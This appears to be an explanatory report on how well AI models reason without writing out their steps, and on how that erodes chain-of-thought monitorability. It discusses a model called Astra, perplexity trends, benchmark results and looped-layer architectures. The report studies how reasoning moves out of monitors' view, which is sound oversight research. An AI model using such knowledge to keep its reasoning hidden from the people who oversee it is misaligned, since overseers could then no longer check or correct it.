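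All the models scored lower on the new versions, and Astra's lead shrank to a factor of about three. Astra must therefore have been doing more real calculation than the others, though not necessarily one step at a time, because a model could combine swaps in pairs, as theorists have shown for rearrangements of five objects.

The test has no scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 because Anthropic's system blocked the requests as possible attempts to copy or reverse-engineer the models.

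### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

On 10 November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which reported that models reason better without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes also help. A base model is one that has been trained to predict text but has had no further training.

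Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub> are the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p<sub>1</sub> + … + log p<sub>N</sub>) / N)

A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens.

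A plausible reason for the link is that predicting human text well requires some ability to calculate without writing. During this first stage of training, a model predicts every token in a single forward pass and can't write anything down first. Much human text leaves out the working. For example, a report may give the costs of two items and then their total, and to predict the total well, the model has to add the numbers internally.

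Two weeks later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published perplexity scores for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-4 and earlier, and argued that companies should use the measure to set shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that the scores had hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They began to improve with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 scored far better than GPT-5.2. Comparisons between GPT-4 and later models are imperfect because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4, which affects the scores.

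Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, accuracy without written steps more than doubled on Greenblatt's arithmetic expressions, while measured perplexity stayed flat. Something other than perplexity must have caused that rise, unless the change of tokens hid an improvement in prediction. Later training on mathematics is one possible cause. The timing of the larger jump does fit an explanation based on perplexity, since Astra appeared when perplexity was falling quickly.

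*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is associated with better unwritten reasoning, and argues that architectural changes can add to the effect. The post calls on all the leading companies to publish the relationship between perplexity and unwritten reasoning in their models, as OpenAI has done.

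Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) gives some of the post's figures, but an AI model wrote this summary with little human supervision, so they are less reliable than the other figures here. According to the summary, OpenAI included Astra when fitting its trend, which made the model look normal for its perplexity. When draganover fitted the trend to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. The summary also gives a time horizon of 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50, for an OpenAI model that was still internal.

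Barlark also describes how difficult it is to include Claude, since public access doesn't always allow users to turn reasoning off. The analysis left out any Claude model that reasoned in more than 10% of its replies, and for the others it marked replies with reasoning as wrong. These rules make the included models' scores slightly too low and probably exclude some of the strongest models.

### What could explain the jump

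Before running his own tests, Subramani thought the best explanation was contamination, that is, that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems. He dropped this idea after Astra did well on questions he had just made up. The results on LatentMathBench are also evidence against contamination, because its programs are random. Contamination could still have inflated the score on competition maths, where the problems come from published contests. The gain from filler tokens suggests that Astra had not simply memorised all of these problems, although extra tokens sometimes help models recall facts too.

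The revised versions of LatentMathBench showed that shortcuts explain part of the lead, but a factor of about three remained. Subramani thinks Astra may have skipped steps in a few of his chains but probably not in most. His questions combine facts so unusually that it is hard to see what familiar association could connect the start of a chain to its end.

Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to growing intelligence and not to "architecture changes". Pachocki also said that the trend did not depend on architecture. Raschka likewise expects that most of the improvement came from better data and training, with looping helping a little. He also describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computing per token and the same number of weights. The looped models needed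 an estimated 6.8 to 18% less computing in training to predict text equally well. Raschka takes this as evidence that looping is worthwhile, but a gain of that size would not by itself explain Astra's jump.

However, that comparison measures average prediction, and a small average gain could hide a large one on the few tokens that need many sequential steps. Subramani finds "more intelligent" an unsatisfying explanation because it doesn't identify the mechanism that lets a model retrieve five facts in a row. He hypothesizes that looping is unusually good for this. Each loop gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers, and the model can pass a full set of activations to the next loop, which carries far more information than a written token.

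The limit of twice GPT-4's depth doesn't rule this out. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites Redwood's tests of open models, in which models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, taking GPT-5.5's from three minutes to 19. The match with the estimate for Astra is partly luck. The open models differed in more than depth, the researchers had little confidence in the exact figure, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. GPT-5.5's depth is also unknown. If it was already as deep as Astra, extra depth can't explain the difference between them.

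LatentMathBench's results make it unlikely that depth alone caused the jump. Astra followed chains seven times as long as GPT-4 could in the first version, with at most twice the depth, so either GPT-4 left much of its depth unused or Astra does more with each layer. Better training could explain either, and looping could also explain the second.

If Barlark's figures are right, Astra also reasons better without written steps than its perplexity predicts. That would be evidence that a general improvement in prediction does not fully explain the jump. It would not show that looping was responsible, because any other change that OpenAI made between the two generations, such as new data for later training, could also have caused the difference.

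To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare two models with the same depth, data and perplexity, only one of which loops its layers. A simpler test would be to run Astra with different numbers of loops and see whether the longest chain it can follow changes. Outsiders can't run either test, because OpenAI controls the weights and has not said whether Astra loops its layers.
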